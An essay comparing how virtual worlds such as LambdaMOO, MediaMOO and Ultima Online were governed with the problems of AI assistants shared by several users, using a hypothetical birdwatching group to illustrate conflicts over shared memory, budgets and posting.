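# Governance lessons from virtual worlds for AI assistants shared by many users

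## Why compare a shared AI assistant with an online world?

A virtual world is an online place that many people use at once and whose state persists after they leave. Examples include the online game *World of Warcraft*, *Second Life*, Minecraft servers and, on a loose definition, Discord's chat communities. People have built and governed virtual worlds since 1978. Shared AI assistants are much newer. A shared assistant is one AI system that serves several people through common memory, tools, permissions or output. A work team might keep one in its chat channel, and a household might use one to plan meals and order groceries.

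In both settings, people who want different things can alter something the others depend on, such as land, buildings and goods in a virtual world, or memory, files, settings and money in an assistant. Somebody also has technical control of the whole system and can change its terms. Operators of virtual worlds have managed this arrangement for decades, but research on assistants with many users has barely begun. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call their paper, *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, the first systematic study. Companies that sell assistants have meanwhile borrowed vocabulary from games. Cat Wu, a head of product at the AI company Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that its earlier Claude products were "very single player", whereas Claude Tag, which a whole Slack channel uses together, was "multiplayer". The shared vocabulary is little evidence of a deeper likeness, which depends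 on who controls each kind of system and what its users can do to one another.

### Who runs a virtual world

Richard Bartle (2010), in *From MUDs to MMORPGs*, gives a stricter definition than the one above. Several people must be present in the same environment, which continues to exist while they are away. They act in real time, each through a character. The world must also be automated, with rules in its software, its "physics", that fully determine what visitors can change. Automation matters for governance because software can enforce a rule by making the forbidden act impossible, whereas a written rule has to be applied by people, who can be absent, partial or open to persuasion.

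Bartle and Roy Trubshaw wrote MUD ("Multi-User Dungeon") at the University of Essex in 1978. Bartle considers it probably the first virtual world, though he admits he has a stake in the answer, and some games on the University of Illinois's PLATO network come close. MUD was entirely text. Players typed commands and read what happened. Its descendants, also called MUDs, spread through university computer science departments, where volunteers ran them and most people played for free. By 1993 they accounted for a tenth of the traffic on NSFnet, then the backbone of the American internet. Some dropped the game altogether. In a MOO ("MUD, Object-Oriented"), users built the places and objects and programmed how they behaved. LambdaMOO, which opened in 1990, became the best known.

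Companies took over the largest worlds in the second half of the 1990s. In 1997 the team behind *Ultima Online* hoped for perhaps 40,000 players, and within a year it had 100,000, each paying $9.95 a month. *EverQuest* followed in 1999 and *World of Warcraft* in 2004, and the latter had some 11 million players when Bartle wrote. In these "massively multiplayer online" games, or MMOs, the company owns the machines, writes the code and employs the people who answer complaints. *Second Life*, which the company Linden Lab opened in 2003, is a mixed case. It has no game in it, and its users make all the content and sell it to one another for a currency they can buy with real money, but Linden Lab still runs the world.

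This gives a company a great deal of power. Raph Koster, the lead designer of *Ultima Online*, spoke of having "godlike power" as an operator to watch users, analyse their data and control what they see, in a talk republished by Koster's current firm, Playable Worlds. Koster had drafted a declaration of players' rights in 2000, and said that fewer than five worlds had ever agreed to grant any.

Minecraft is a building game whose publisher lets anyone host a copy of the world, called a server. In *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019) studied amateur servers with between two and 2,000 users. Usually, one self-appointed administrator had complete control and chose from a large stock of plugins (add-on programs) that automate property rights, trade, policing or voting. Approaches varied widely. One group of friends installed no rules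 and scolded offenders in person. Another server used code to prevent visitors from changing anything. On a third, players offered bounties on people who had wronged them. Few administrators gave users a formal part in changing the rules, and Frey and colleagues describe the servers as "not democratic by default".

On Discord, a chat platform that began among gamers, a "server" is a community with its own channels for conversation, its own rules, and roles that determine what each member may do. Discord belongs in the comparison because it has lasting shared spaces, permissions and local administrators, and because members already add AI services such as ChatGPT to their servers as bots. It has no landscape or physics, however, so it doesn't meet Bartle's stricter definition. According to *Discord Unveiled* (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025), the company has always left each server's administrators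 and moderators to set rules and manage behaviour and access. The company still imposes some conditions of its own. For example, a server must keep out graphic and sexual content to be listed in Discovery, the public directory.

So "player-run" describes the volunteers' MUDs and the Minecraft and Discord servers, but not the MMOs or *Second Life*. Even on player-run servers, one player often rules the rest, and on Minecraft and Discord that player operates under a company's terms. A success on a small Minecraft server is weak evidence about what a company with millions of subscribers could do, and vice versa.

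### What sharing adds to an assistant

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers requests in ordinary language. An agent is an assistant with tools that let it search files, run programs, send messages or spend money. It takes several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Usually, as in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), someone makes a request in simple terms, and the agent breaks it into stages and works through them.

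Alignment is the effort to make an AI system do what people intend, within limits that others can accept. In practice, "people" has mostly meant one person at a time. Yang and colleagues trace this to how developers train the models. The training examples normally contain a single user, and the usual method of learning from human ratings reduces everyone's preferences to one score. When several people talk to a model, the chat interfaces the team tested put all their messages into the one slot meant for "the user", with names attached as ordinary text.

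An assistant's principal is a person whose instructions and interests it is meant to serve. An assistant with one principal has to find the action that person would prefer, which may be hard but has an answer. If it has six principals, an action can help two of them and harm a third, so "do what the user wants" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whose wishes count when they conflict.

Principals can also affect each other without open conflict, through shared state, which is anything that one user can change for the others. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) model this as a loop in which the agent reads stored material before it answers and writes to it afterwards. Their simplest example concerns a hospital database. One user asks for a count of patients "last year" and gets the right answer. A second user asks the same question but specifies that "last year" means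 the past 12 months, and the agent stores that definition. A third user, who means the calendar year, then asks the original question and gets a wrong number, with no sign of the error. The second user did nothing wrong, but the agent kept the definition without keeping track of where it applied.

Sharing an assistant is riskier when it has tools. OpenClaw is an agent that people connect to chat services such as Discord, Slack and WhatsApp. According to its documentation, if several people can message one agent that has tools, "each of them can steer that same permission set". Giving each person a separate conversation helps with privacy, but anyone who can message the agent can still try to make it do anything it is permitted to do.

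### Six birdwatchers and one assistant

When OpenAI first let several people share a conversation with ChatGPT, Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) named hobby communities among the likely users. Suppose six birdwatchers share an agent. It has a common memory of their sightings, plans and habits. It also has a budget of $40 a month for paid services and may post on the group's public page in the group's name. Marta set it up and holds the administrator's account, which makes her the operator. The company that trained the underlying model is the provider. All six members are principals.

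This arrangement looks more like a Discord server than an MMO, because a local administrator runs it under a distant company's terms. In a workplace, the employer would take Marta's place. The shared budget is also realistic. According to Anthropic's *Put Claude Tag to work*, the organisation pays for Claude Tag's work in a channel, no matter who asked for it.

Three kinds of conflict can arise among the six.

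Owen wants the assistant to announce every rare bird at once so that other people can go and see it. Dilip wants nest sites kept secret because crowds disturb the birds. Both men are sincere and use the assistant as intended, but their preferences are incompatible, and no amount of skill would let the assistant satisfy both about the same nest. If they disagreed only about the length of reports, the assistant could write a long version for Owen and a short one for Dilip. But the group has only one public page, and a nest's location can't be made secret again after it is published.

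After a quarrel, Colin orders pointless paid analyses until the month's $40 is gone, then has the assistant store a false starting time for Saturday's walk. This is griefing, which means deliberately spoiling a system for its other users, often by means the system permits. Colin stole no password, and any member may make the kinds of requests he made. Minecraft administrators face the same problem with fire and TNT, which most players enjoy responsibly but a few use to wreck what others have built. Colin's false entry differs from an honest mistake only in intent, and the stored note looks the same in either case.

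Rule changes are the third source of trouble. Marta might decide that only she can approve posts, or the provider might change something without consulting her. OpenAI expanded group chats to all logged-in users in November 2025 (*Introducing group chats in ChatGPT*, 2025). It began to close them on 9 July 2026, after which nobody could start or join one and existing chats were to become read-only (*Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*). A group that had planned its outings there kept its history but had to find somewhere else to talk.

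### Leaving, arguing, and when a lesson carries over

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond when an organisation serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Dilip can stop using the assistant, or he can press Marta to keep nest sites off the public page. A complaint often carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave.

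Minecraft players who dislike how one server is run go to another or start their own, which can leave the administrator with an empty world. Frey and colleagues think this competition makes servers responsive as a group even though each one is an autocracy. The same pressure seems to work much less well among cryptocurrencies, even though their holders can also sell and go elsewhere. Frey and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because switching currencies is harder. A currency holder has to sell an investment, leave something of value behind and coordinate the move with others, while a Minecraft player has to do little or none of this.

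By the same reasoning, a lesson from a virtual world applies to a shared assistant only if the mechanism that produced it is also present in the assistant. The lesson from Minecraft should therefore be "operators behave when users can leave without losing much", which names a condition one can check, rather than "users can leave, so operators will behave". In Dilip's case, one would ask whether he can take a copy of his years of sightings, whether another assistant could use it, and whether Marta loses anything when he goes. Even an easy exit would solve only part of his problem, because the nest sites he has already told the assistant about stay in the common memory, where Owen can still ask for them to be published.

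Rules in code need the same care. The Minecraft server that stopped visitors from changing anything worked because the software gave them no way to do so. Marta can do the same by removing the assistant's posting tool or by having the software hold every post until she approves it. If she instead writes "never reveal a nest site" into the assistant's instructions, that is a written rule, which the assistant must interpret each time Owen finds a new way to ask.

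## What happened when LambdaMOO's operators left social decisions to the users?

Marta, who runs the birdwatchers' assistant, might decide to keep the software working and leave the six members to settle everything else, including their quarrels. The operators of LambdaMOO, a text world on a computer at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, tried much the same thing with thousands of users from December 1992 to May 1996. The operators eventually took back the discretion to make social decisions, and the users voted by almost three to one to let them.

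### The wizards step back

Pavel Curtis, a Xerox researcher, opened LambdaMOO in October 1990 and ran it with a few other early players. They were called "wizards", and their accounts had powers over the database that no other player's had. The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin calls them benevolent dictators in her chapter of Ludlow (2001), *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias*. They wrote the rules of conduct, judged disputes and, in the worst cases, destroyed a player's character. They also decided who deserved a larger quota, the disk space in which a player could build rooms and objects.

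By late 1992 more than 800 people from almost 30 countries were connecting each week, and the wizards could not keep up. On 9 December Curtis announced that the wizards were leaving "the discipline/manners/arbitration business". They would now act as systems programmers, keeping LambdaMOO running, improving its software and preventing unauthorised access. Curtis presented this as treating the players like adults, though the players had no say in it. He acknowledged that he could still shut LambdaMOO down, but told the players not to worry about it.

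### The Bungle affair

On a Monday night in March 1993, a character named Mr. Bungle brought a "voodoo doll" into LambdaMOO's crowded living room. The doll was a small program that displayed whatever its owner typed on everyone's screen as the action of another character. Bungle used it to show several characters in sexual and violent acts that their players had not chosen. Throwing him out of the room didn't stop him, because the doll worked at a distance. He stopped only when a veteran player caged him with another program.

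The journalist Julian Dibbell wrote about the incident in *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993) and retold it at the MIT Communications Forum's *Democracy in Cyberspace* (1994). One of the victims, who played as legba, demanded that Bungle be "toaded", LambdaMOO's word for permanent deletion. Only a wizard could do that, and the wizards had said they would no longer make social decisions. To persuade them, the players would have to show that the community wanted Bungle toaded, but the community had no vote, court or assembly through which to express its wishes.

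Dibbell describes four camps. Some players pointed out that no rule forbade what Bungle had done, and proposed writing laws and setting up courts. Others wanted the wizards to rule again. A third group recommended the "gag" command, which hides another player's text from one's own screen, although everyone else in the living room would still have seen the scene. The self-described anarchists, legba among them, wanted to get rid of Bungle without having rulers. At most a hundred of some 1,500 regulars joined the argument. A meeting on the third day lasted hours without reaching a decision. One wizard who attended judged that there was a consensus, and quietly deleted Bungle.

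A wizard had thus made the kind of decision that the wizards had given up. They probably couldn't have avoided making one, since refusing to act would have settled the matter in Bungle's favour. The player whose character was deleted soon returned as Dr. Jest, using a new internet account.

When Curtis came back from a business trip, he set up a system of petitions and ballots that let players give the wizards binding instructions. It was running by the summer of 1993. He introduced this system by decree too, as a few players complained at the time, according to *help manners* (Stivale, 1997).

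### How a petition became a rule

Anyone whose character was at least 30 days old, except a guest, could write a petition. It could ask for any change that needed technical work to reach a social goal, such as an escape-proof jail or a different petition system. Each petition had its own mailing list for debate. Once ten players had signed, the author could send it to the wizards for "vetting". According to Mnookin, a wizard was supposed to approve it if it met five criteria:

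1. Its subject was appropriate for a petition.
2. It was precise enough for the wizard to understand how to carry it out.
3. It was technically feasible.
4. It was unlikely to endanger the working of LambdaMOO.
5. It was unlikely to conflict with real-world laws or regulations.

The wizards could not refuse a petition on the grounds that they thought it unwise. When they did refuse one, its author could revise it in response to their comments and resubmit it. The wizards also wrote notes on how they would program the change, so that people knew what they were likely to get before they voted.

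A vetted petition then needed signatures equal to 5 percent of the average number of votes on all ballots, and it expired if it did not get them in time. With enough signatures, it went to a two-week ballot. It passed only if at least twice as many people voted for it as against it, and abstentions did not count.

In the spring of 1994, a petition recommended toading as the penalty for virtual rape. Because everything in LambdaMOO was typed text, the petition had to define the offence. It treated a command that displayed a character doing something as an "act". Saying, paging and whispering counted as "speech", which it mostly exempted. A petition needed ten signatures to go to the wizards. The 5 percent rule would then require 50 signatures if ballots drew an average of 1,000 votes. The requirement that spring seems to have been higher, since Amy Bruckman, who ran a similar world at MIT,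 told the MIT Communications Forum that a petition needed 177. That is more than 5 percent of even the largest vote Mnookin records, so the rule had probably changed between the two accounts.

On the ballot, 541 people voted for the petition, 379 voted against it, and 167 abstained. The petition needed twice as many votes for as against, which meant 758. It fell 217 votes short, although 59 percent of those who took a side supported it.

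Voters had approved 44 ballots by February 1996. Many concerned everyday matters, such as transferring quota, limiting population growth, or letting experienced players eject a badly behaved guest for an hour. The system worked roughly as Curtis had hoped on questions like these.

### Arbitration

The players also voted to create a system for settling disputes. Its arbitrators were volunteers who had been members for at least four months. A player who had suffered an actual injury could open a case against one other player. The two agreed on an arbitrator or were assigned one at random. The arbitrator heard both sides and posted a decision to a mailing list, where anybody could comment. The losing side could not appeal, but the other arbitrators could overturn the decision if at least five of them voted against it and fewer voted for it.

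Volunteer arbitrators could impose heavy penalties. They could change a player's quota, destroy their objects, reduce their powers, order community service, ban them for a time or toad them (permanently delete their character). But a decision could bind only the two people in the case and could not affect anything outside LambdaMOO. Arbitrators could not make general rules, and they did not have to follow earlier decisions.

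Arbitration on LambdaMOO could end a dispute over something players shared without settling the general question behind it. A player called Yib kept a list of outdoor places where aircraft could land. She left off Margeaux's helicopter pad, which was attached to the second floor of a house, because it wasn't outdoor enough. Margeaux argued that so many people now relied on the list that it was public transport and no longer Yib's own. As a compromise, Yib published her criteria and changed the code so that people could always land on their own pads. But the arbitrator had no power to decide when a private object becomes public, so the next players with the same problem would have to start again. Arguments about harassment also started over with each new case.

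Arbitration was also open to manipulation. In 1994 an arbitrator suspended the player SamIAm for six months, in his absence. Stivale reports that nobody had published the specific charges and that one of the accusers had meanwhile complained to the system administrator at SamIAm's real-life workplace. Stivale was on friendly terms with SamIAm, and a LambdaMOO wizard has denied that the proceedings were secret. Even so, the affair damaged confidence in arbitration well beyond the people involved.

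### More law or less

By 1995 hardly anyone was happy with arbitration, but players disagreed about the remedy. Mnookin divides the politically active players into "formalizers", who wanted more law, and "resisters", who wanted less or none. Most resisters thought LambdaMOO was a game that other people were taking too seriously. The formalizers wanted disputes settled properly, but Mnookin thinks law also had a symbolic use for them, because having a supreme court would suggest that LambdaMOO was more than a game. Some resisters had a more political objection. One opposed the proposed court, arguing that it would entrench broken rules when LambdaMOO needed more room to experiment.

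In the spring of 1995, players voted on whether to create a court called the Judicial Review Board. Its elected members would have had the authority to interpret rules. Players could also have used it to challenge a wizard who refused to vet a petition or programmed one wrongly, which they had no formal way to do. More people voted for the board than against it, but it did not get the two-thirds it needed to pass.

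The formalizers tried twice to pass a bill of rights. The more ambitious version would have protected privacy, control over one's property, free expression, due process and freedom from harassment. It would also have created a legislature in which anyone could take part. Players discussed it for more than a year, but it never reached a vote because the wizards thought too many implementation details were unclear. The other version reached a ballot and won a majority, but again fell short of two-thirds.

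The resisters did worse. One of their ballots would have let players opt out of arbitration and instead hit each other with virtual plastic bats, with a 24-hour ban for anyone who took enough hits. It lost 345 to 376, with 268 abstentions. A proposal to abolish arbitration also failed.

The formalizers could win majorities but not the two-thirds they needed, and the resisters could not win majorities, so a system that almost everybody complained about stayed in place. The two-to-one rule protected minorities, but it also protected existing rules. Only about a fifth of the eligible players who logged on during a typical ballot voted, which can't have helped proposals reach two-thirds.

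Mnookin contrasts this with the legal theorist Roberto Unger's hope that people who understood their institutions as human inventions would keep them easy to change. Everyone on LambdaMOO knew that somebody had programmed its institutions and could program different ones. Being able to change the code easily did not help players agree. Many of the most committed players still wanted firmer structures, and arguing over how firm to make them used up the energy that might have gone into trying new ones.

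### Why "technical" work kept turning social

In making their promise, the wizards assumed they could do technical work without making social decisions. Mnookin points out that somebody has to turn the words of a petition into a program. The program must specify whatever the wording leaves open, so whoever writes it decides what the petition means in all the cases its author didn't think of. Even the voting software contained political choices. Players had to scroll through a petition before they could sign it, and the running totals stayed hidden until a ballot closed, which discouraged tactical voting.

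Vetting petitions had the same problem. One petition would have let players settle disputes with a game of Scrabble. The wizards rejected it because two friends could invent a dispute, agree that the winner should get more quota, and so bypass the proper channels for obtaining it. They were probably right, but they were predicting how people would cheat, which is hardly a technical judgement.

On LambdaMOO, fixing a bug could decide a political dispute. In January 1995 a character called Tchinek, who claimed to represent a group of players, set out to test the arbitration system. He had found that arbitrators could not hear cases involving anyone they had previously been in dispute with, so he opened a dispute against every arbitrator on LambdaMOO and then withdrew them all, which left nobody eligible to judge him. Stivale relates that the wizards patched the loophole immediately. By repairing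 the software, they also decided that Tchinek would stand trial while he was openly disputing the system's right to try him. The two arbitrators who eventually heard the cases thought that the system needed fixing and that Tchinek should not be punished.

Marta would soon run into this problem if she promised to handle only the technical side of the birdwatchers' assistant, because she would still have to choose how long its shared memory keeps an entry. Any setting, including the default, would favour someone. Deleting entries after a month would make Dilip's nest sites safer but lose Owen's records, so Owen would do better if entries never expired.

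### The wizards take discretion back

On 16 May 1996 the wizards posted "LambdaMOO Takes Another Direction", which Stivale reprints in full. They wrote that no clear boundary separated, or could ever separate, technical decisions from social ones. They said they had been making social decisions all along and would now do so openly. They also said they would no longer put up with players harassing them each time they failed to keep an impossible promise. The harassment followed from the lack of a clear boundary, because after 1992 players could object to a wizard making a social decision at all, as well as to the decision itself.

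Petitions and arbitration continued, but the wizards could now reinterpret or veto any clause of a ballot that had passed, and could veto an arbitrator's decision. They would no longer try to justify everything they did. They invited players to design better institutions, and admitted that arbitration had become too entrenched for the petition system to change. But they ruled out elected wizards whom Curtis did not trust, and also a "wizard machine" that would run administrative programs with no human involved. They argued that LambdaMOO ran on one computer at one site, under real laws, and that someone would be held responsible for it.

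The wizards also let any eligible voter start a "shutdown petition", with fixed wording they had approved in advance. If it collected the usual number of signatures, the players would vote on whether to close LambdaMOO permanently. An ordinary measure needed two votes in favour for every vote against, but a shutdown needed only a tie and would take effect after a grace period of eight weeks. The wizards presented the petition as an alternative to civil disobedience and to making their lives miserable. Presumably they also did not want to keep running LambdaMOO against the will of half its voters.

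The day after the announcement, a player proposed a petition to approve it. According to Mnookin, some players thought the vote was absurd because the wizards held the power regardless of the result, and one compared it to consenting to the sunrise. The petition passed by 321 votes to 111, with 272 abstentions. Mnookin attributes the result partly to resignation and partly to exhaustion after years of bickering. Some players also thought rule by wizards worked better.

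A shutdown petition reached the ballot in March 1997. Players cast 95 votes to close LambdaMOO and 1,406 to keep it open, with 68 abstentions, the highest turnout it had seen. The ballot gave players no way to keep the world and reject its government, so someone who detested the new direction but had friends there would still have voted to stay open. The result therefore can't be read as a vote of confidence in the wizards. In Hirschman's terms, players had demanded voice, a say in how the world was run, and the wizards had responded by offering a collective exit, the option to shut it down. Others asked why unhappy players should be able to destroy the place for everyone when they could log off.

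There were fewer disputes after the announcement. Players with a complaint could now find a sympathetic wizard and ask for help. In the following year, nobody created a major new institution to replace the old ones.

### MediaMOO's elected council

LambdaMOO's direct democracy worried Bruckman. In the spring of 1994 it had 21 petitions in circulation, with hundreds of messages about them. She told the MIT Communications Forum that she had no time to read them all and did not want to give power to the kind of people who did. Her own world, MediaMOO, was quieter, with about 1,000 members. It was for media researchers, who had to apply to join and appeared under their real names. Elected representatives seemed to suit it better than direct democracy. Some commercial games later tried elected representatives too.

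The demand for a council came from members whose friends' applications Bruckman had rejected and who wanted to know who made such decisions. From November 1993, a member needed the votes of 15 others to join the council. Bruckman left most of the rest for the councillors to work out, and they chose to decide by consensus. They were stricter than she had been, refusing applicants more readily even though two councillors had to agree on each refusal. They also ended anonymity for guests.

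MediaMOO's council ran into trouble because nobody had settled what it was for. According to Stivale, its role was only advisory. When the SamIAm case spread from LambdaMOO in June 1994, the council voted to exclude him from MediaMOO as well, although some of his accusers sat on it. Bruckman accepted the decision, but reversed it after opening a public discussion. By the end of the summer the council had dissolved itself, and she was again in sole charge, with a few technical helpers.

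Bruckman called MediaMOO's council a failed experiment in a talk at MIT's *Virtue and Virtuality* (1996). The abstract describes a year of increasingly bitter arguments over trivial issues, with no real benefit to the community, and notes that she had never clearly defined the councillors' duties or authority. LambdaMOO's procedures, by contrast, were detailed enough to block almost any large change. Neither design removed the owner's power to overrule it. Bruckman had acknowledged this in 1994, when she said MediaMOO could not overcome some barriers as long as MIT owned the machine.

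MediaMOO stayed busy after its council ended, until about 1996. Bruckman and Carlos Jensen later examined its decline in a chapter of *Building Virtual Communities* (Renninger and Shumar, 2002), and the lack of an elected government was not among the five causes they listed. The biggest single factor was the departure of a group of writing teachers, who took between a third and a half of the active members with them. The teachers had wanted to bring their students, but MediaMOO admitted only researchers, so they moved to another MOO, which a founder of their group already administered. Bruckman and Jensen think the researchers-only rule was essential to MediaMOO's appeal.

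## How did online games accommodate players who wanted incompatible things?

MediaMOO kept its researchers-only rule and lost the writing teachers. A company that charges a monthly fee would rather keep both groups, so commercial games tried several ways of letting people with incompatible wishes use one world. Much of that effort went into the conflict between players who wanted to attack others and players who did not want to be attacked.

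### Bartle's four kinds of player

Bartle described this conflict in *Summary of The Discussion Hat*, a long memo to MUD's wizards that he signed only as Richard. He sorted players by whether they enjoyed the game or the people in it, and by whether they liked to act or to have things happen to them. Achievers act on the game, collecting treasure and points. Explorers like the game to surprise them, and look for its odd corners and bugs. Socialisers are interested in other people and treat the game as common ground. Killers act on other people, mostly by wrecking what those people are doing. Bartle added that few players are pure examples and that most drift between types.

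Most of these tastes can coexist, since an explorer loses little when an achiever gains a level. Killers are different because, on Bartle's account, they enjoy knowing that someone is "very upset by what you've just done". A killer who could attack only willing opponents would not get the upset he enjoys. A game can satisfy players who just like fighting other people without giving them unwilling victims.

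Bartle thought that the balance between killers and achievers would correct itself. When killers dominated, achievers stopped playing or took up exploring and socialising, which left the killers with nobody to attack but each other. The number of killers then fell, and the achievers came back. He estimated that about six months separated the violent and peaceful phases. This was one operator's impression of one small game, and he assumed that the achievers would come back.

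### Habitat's divided poll

Lucasfilm Games met the same disagreement in the 1980s while testing Habitat, a cartoon world for the Commodore 64 home computer. Its developers supplied guns because they wanted players to face "real moral choices". *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* (Morningstar and Farmer, 1990) reports that a character who was shot reappeared at home holding his own head, without anything he had been carrying. Players could also snatch objects from each other and run. They argued about whether a character was an extension of a person or just a piece in a game, and one player began shooting other characters at random to make a point.

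Habitat's developers polled the players about murder in the game. Half said it was a crime and had no place there, while the other half said it was an important part of the fun.

As a compromise, the developers changed the software so that gunplay and direct theft worked only outside the city limits. The argument continued, since thieves could still take things that people had put down for a moment, and the violence in the wilderness still bothered some players. One opponent of violence, a Greek Orthodox priest in real life, founded a church whose members were not allowed to carry weapons or steal, and it became popular. Players elected a sheriff from three candidates, but the developers could not work out what powers to give him, and the test ended before they could act on a referendum on the question.

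Players could be shot only outside the city limits. But half of those polled had objected to murder being in the world at all, and the rule did not address their objection.

### Why killers drove other players out of Ultima Online

*Ultima Online* opened in 1997 with safe towns and a dangerous countryside, and at first players had no other protection. Many MUDs had used a "PK switch" (for "player killing"), which let each player choose whether to fight others. Koster had played and worked on such MUDs, and wrote in *A UO postmortem of sorts* (2000) that the experience had been "universally lousy" and that the team had hoped players would make the world safe themselves. The team had also designed the game for 300 players, and had to rework it for 3,000 about nine months before release.

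Gangs of killers soon waited at busy spots outside the towns. Killing other players paid well because they tended to carry far more wealth than equally dangerous monsters. Sanderson (2000), then a developer at the rival company Simutronics, describes in *Online Justice Systems* how the gangs' victims stood naked outside the banks, begging for money to buy new equipment.

Some players fought back. Virtually Blind's *Justice in Ultima Online* describes guardians who patrolled dangerous areas, and one group that gave a notorious killer an ultimatum. But ordinary players had more to lose in a fight than the killers did. An ordinary player who died lost property and an evening's work, whereas the killers, according to a game developer's blog, Zen of Design, were the best fighters and accepted dying as routine. The same developer points out that guard duty is a lousy job, while robbery is fun.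 Guards also protected players who hadn't helped, so everyone had good reason to leave the job to somebody else. Koster, who had expected players to act for the good of the community, later concluded that they were mostly selfish.

Crooked Timber's *More Broadswords, Less Crime?* (2003) reports that the man in charge of the game told unhappy customers to "cease their complaining, rise to the challenge". Many cancelled their subscriptions instead. According to MMO Fallout's *Ultima Online*, Gordon Walton, later the game's executive producer, said that it was losing over 70 percent of new players within 60 days and blamed the killing. These departures did not produce Bartle's cycle. Most of the people who left stayed away, and new customers, who were the easiest targets, presumably kept replacing them.

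### How killers gamed the reputation systems

Players who wanted to police the world complained that they could not keep track of who had done what, so the software began tracking it for them. The first system, notoriety, put every kind of conduct on one scale, which made it a poor way to identify criminals, as Koster (1998) acknowledged in *So Let's Get Practical*. Its replacement, the reputation system, was meant to detect little besides murder.

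Under the new system, every character began as "innocent", with a blue name. Anyone who attacked or robbed an innocent turned grey for a while, and others could then attack him freely. A murder victim could report the killer and put a bounty on him. After five reported murders in a short period, the killer became a "murderer" with a red name. Anyone could kill a murderer on sight, and he could not use shops or his bank account.

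Killers soon learned what the software counted. Sanderson worked out that someone who spent eight hours online between murders could kill a player every day and never reach five. A non-fatal attack brought only the brief grey flag. Killers could also use the flags against their victims by walking into a spell that someone had cast over an area. The software marked the caster as a criminal for hurting them, and they could then kill the caster without penalty. Honest players were flagged too. Sanderson's own character turned grey after accidentally hitting a companion, and a stranger killed and robbed him for it. Over three weeks of play, strangers attacked him about once a day.

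Origin, the studio that ran the game, began keeping longer records of players' murders. One murder count faded after eight hours and determined whether a killer lost skills when he died. Another faded much more slowly and determined whether his name was red. A third counted how often he had gone from blue to red and never faded, so a repeat offender eventually stayed red for good. Killers responded by leaving their characters logged in and unattended until their murder counts faded, or by travelling in bigger groups, according to Altered Gamer's *History Of Multiplayer PC Games*.

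A record was also attached to a character, and a player could make another. Koster compared punishing a character to jailing an empty shell. Some time after leaving the game, he thought that taking away a murderer's ability to kill might have worked. That would at least have deprived killers of something they cared about, which dying evidently did not.

Fighting by agreement caused much less trouble. If two guilds (lasting teams of players) declared war on each other, their members could attack one another without becoming criminals. Guilds could also join a permanent war between Order and Chaos, and Koster told Sanderson that 10 percent of them did so as soon as they could. Evidently, many players who wanted to fight did not need unwilling victims.

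### The split into Trammel and Felucca

In 2000, after Koster had left, Origin added a second, matching land to every copy of the world. Players could still attack anyone in the old land, now called Felucca, but in the new one, Trammel, the software allowed combat between players only by mutual consent. Characters could travel between the two.

Most players moved to Trammel. Walton said the split doubled the number of players, according to Engadget's *Crowfall's Gordon Walton on how Trammel impacted classic Ultima Online* (2015). Altered Gamer reports a rise from 110,000 subscribers to 220,000, while *Best Game Ever*, a forum post summarising a later history of the game, gives a rise from 125,000 to 245,000. These are secondhand recollections, but a report from the time put the total at 250,000 in October 2000, according to SUPERJUMP's *Ancient Worlds, Part 2*.

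It is harder to say how much of the growth came from Trammel, because during the same period Origin also expanded customer service, gave players a way to report abuse and let staff check the chat logs. Zen of Design credits the whole change of culture, including the split, with saving the game. Still, Walton said the game now kept many more of the newcomers whom the killing had been driving off, and that this gain far outweighed the number of fighters it lost.

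The split did little to win back players who had already quit. Walton estimated that there were hundreds of thousands of them and said they had "divorced" the game. About 5 percent came back to try the new version, and very few of those stayed.

In Felucca, the killers had lost what Walton called the "sheep to shear". They could still fight each other but disliked attacking people who could defend themselves, and they became a smaller minority in the game. This fits Bartle's description. Felucca offered unrestricted combat, but the killers had wanted unwilling victims, and most of those had gone to Trammel. No arrangement based on consent could have given the killers what they wanted.

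### Why the split is still in dispute

Koster told The Escapist in 2006 that the split gave up players' self-determination in exchange for security. He believed the penalties for murder had been gradually reducing it, though he gave no figures. He would next have let players found cities and decide whether to allow combat there. Self-government might have worked better once a town could enforce its decisions through the software, which the vigilantes had never been able to do. But Origin would have had to build this system while losing most of its new customers, and its owner, Electronic Arts, was already planning to close the game.

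He also made an argument that can't be judged by subscriber numbers. He thought that defeating real wrongdoers was the most valuable thing players could do in such a world, and that people who could opt out of the danger could no longer be heroes. He would have preferred that players had to make a town safe themselves before the software could keep it safe. Walton defended the split but conceded part of this argument, regretting that the game had become less intense and less "real" for everybody, including those who never wanted to fight.

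Players still disagreed a decade later. In Engadget's *The Game Archaeologist and the Ultima Prize* (2010), one called the split the best thing that could have happened to the game, and another said Trammel "sucked the soul out of" it.

Koster's position had changed by the time he was designing *Star Wars Galaxies*, which opened in 2003. In *A Philosophical Statement on Playerkilling*, he still disliked switches but wrote that, if he had to choose, he would take the player who minded his own business over the one who forced others to play his game. The new game used a fairly conventional switch and set aside part of the map for an experiment in player policing.

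### What separation, zones and opt-in give up

Putting players in separate worlds prevents the conflict most completely. *EverQuest* had ordinary servers, where fighting other players was optional, and others where every player could be attacked. Players on the ordinary servers didn't have to face killers, but they also couldn't meet friends who chose the other servers. Koster objected that this sorts people into like-minded groups, and he wanted online worlds to bring different people together. He also thought servers for fighters would stay nearly empty, because far fewer aggressive players want to live among each other than among peaceful players. The ordinary servers don't have that problem, so separation tends to hurt the aggressive minority more.

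Dividing a world into safe and dangerous zones keeps everybody in one world and lets a player choose danger for an hour, then return to safety. Koster had opposed zones but changed his mind by 2000, though he complained that the borders produced endless exploits. He had also noticed that safe areas tended to be more profitable, even for people who enjoyed danger, so the dangerous areas emptied. An operator can draw people back with better rewards, but then peaceful players who want those rewards have to accept the risk. Trammel and Felucca combined features of zones and separate worlds. Each was a complete land, so a peaceful player could do nearly everything without entering the dangerous one.

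Letting each player opt in to combat allows those who want to fight and those who don't to share the same space. In *EverQuest*, one player could attack another only if both characters were flagged for combat. The flag made it clear who had consented. Simutronics left that judgment to its staff, who disagreed about whether a player who insulted another had agreed to a fight.

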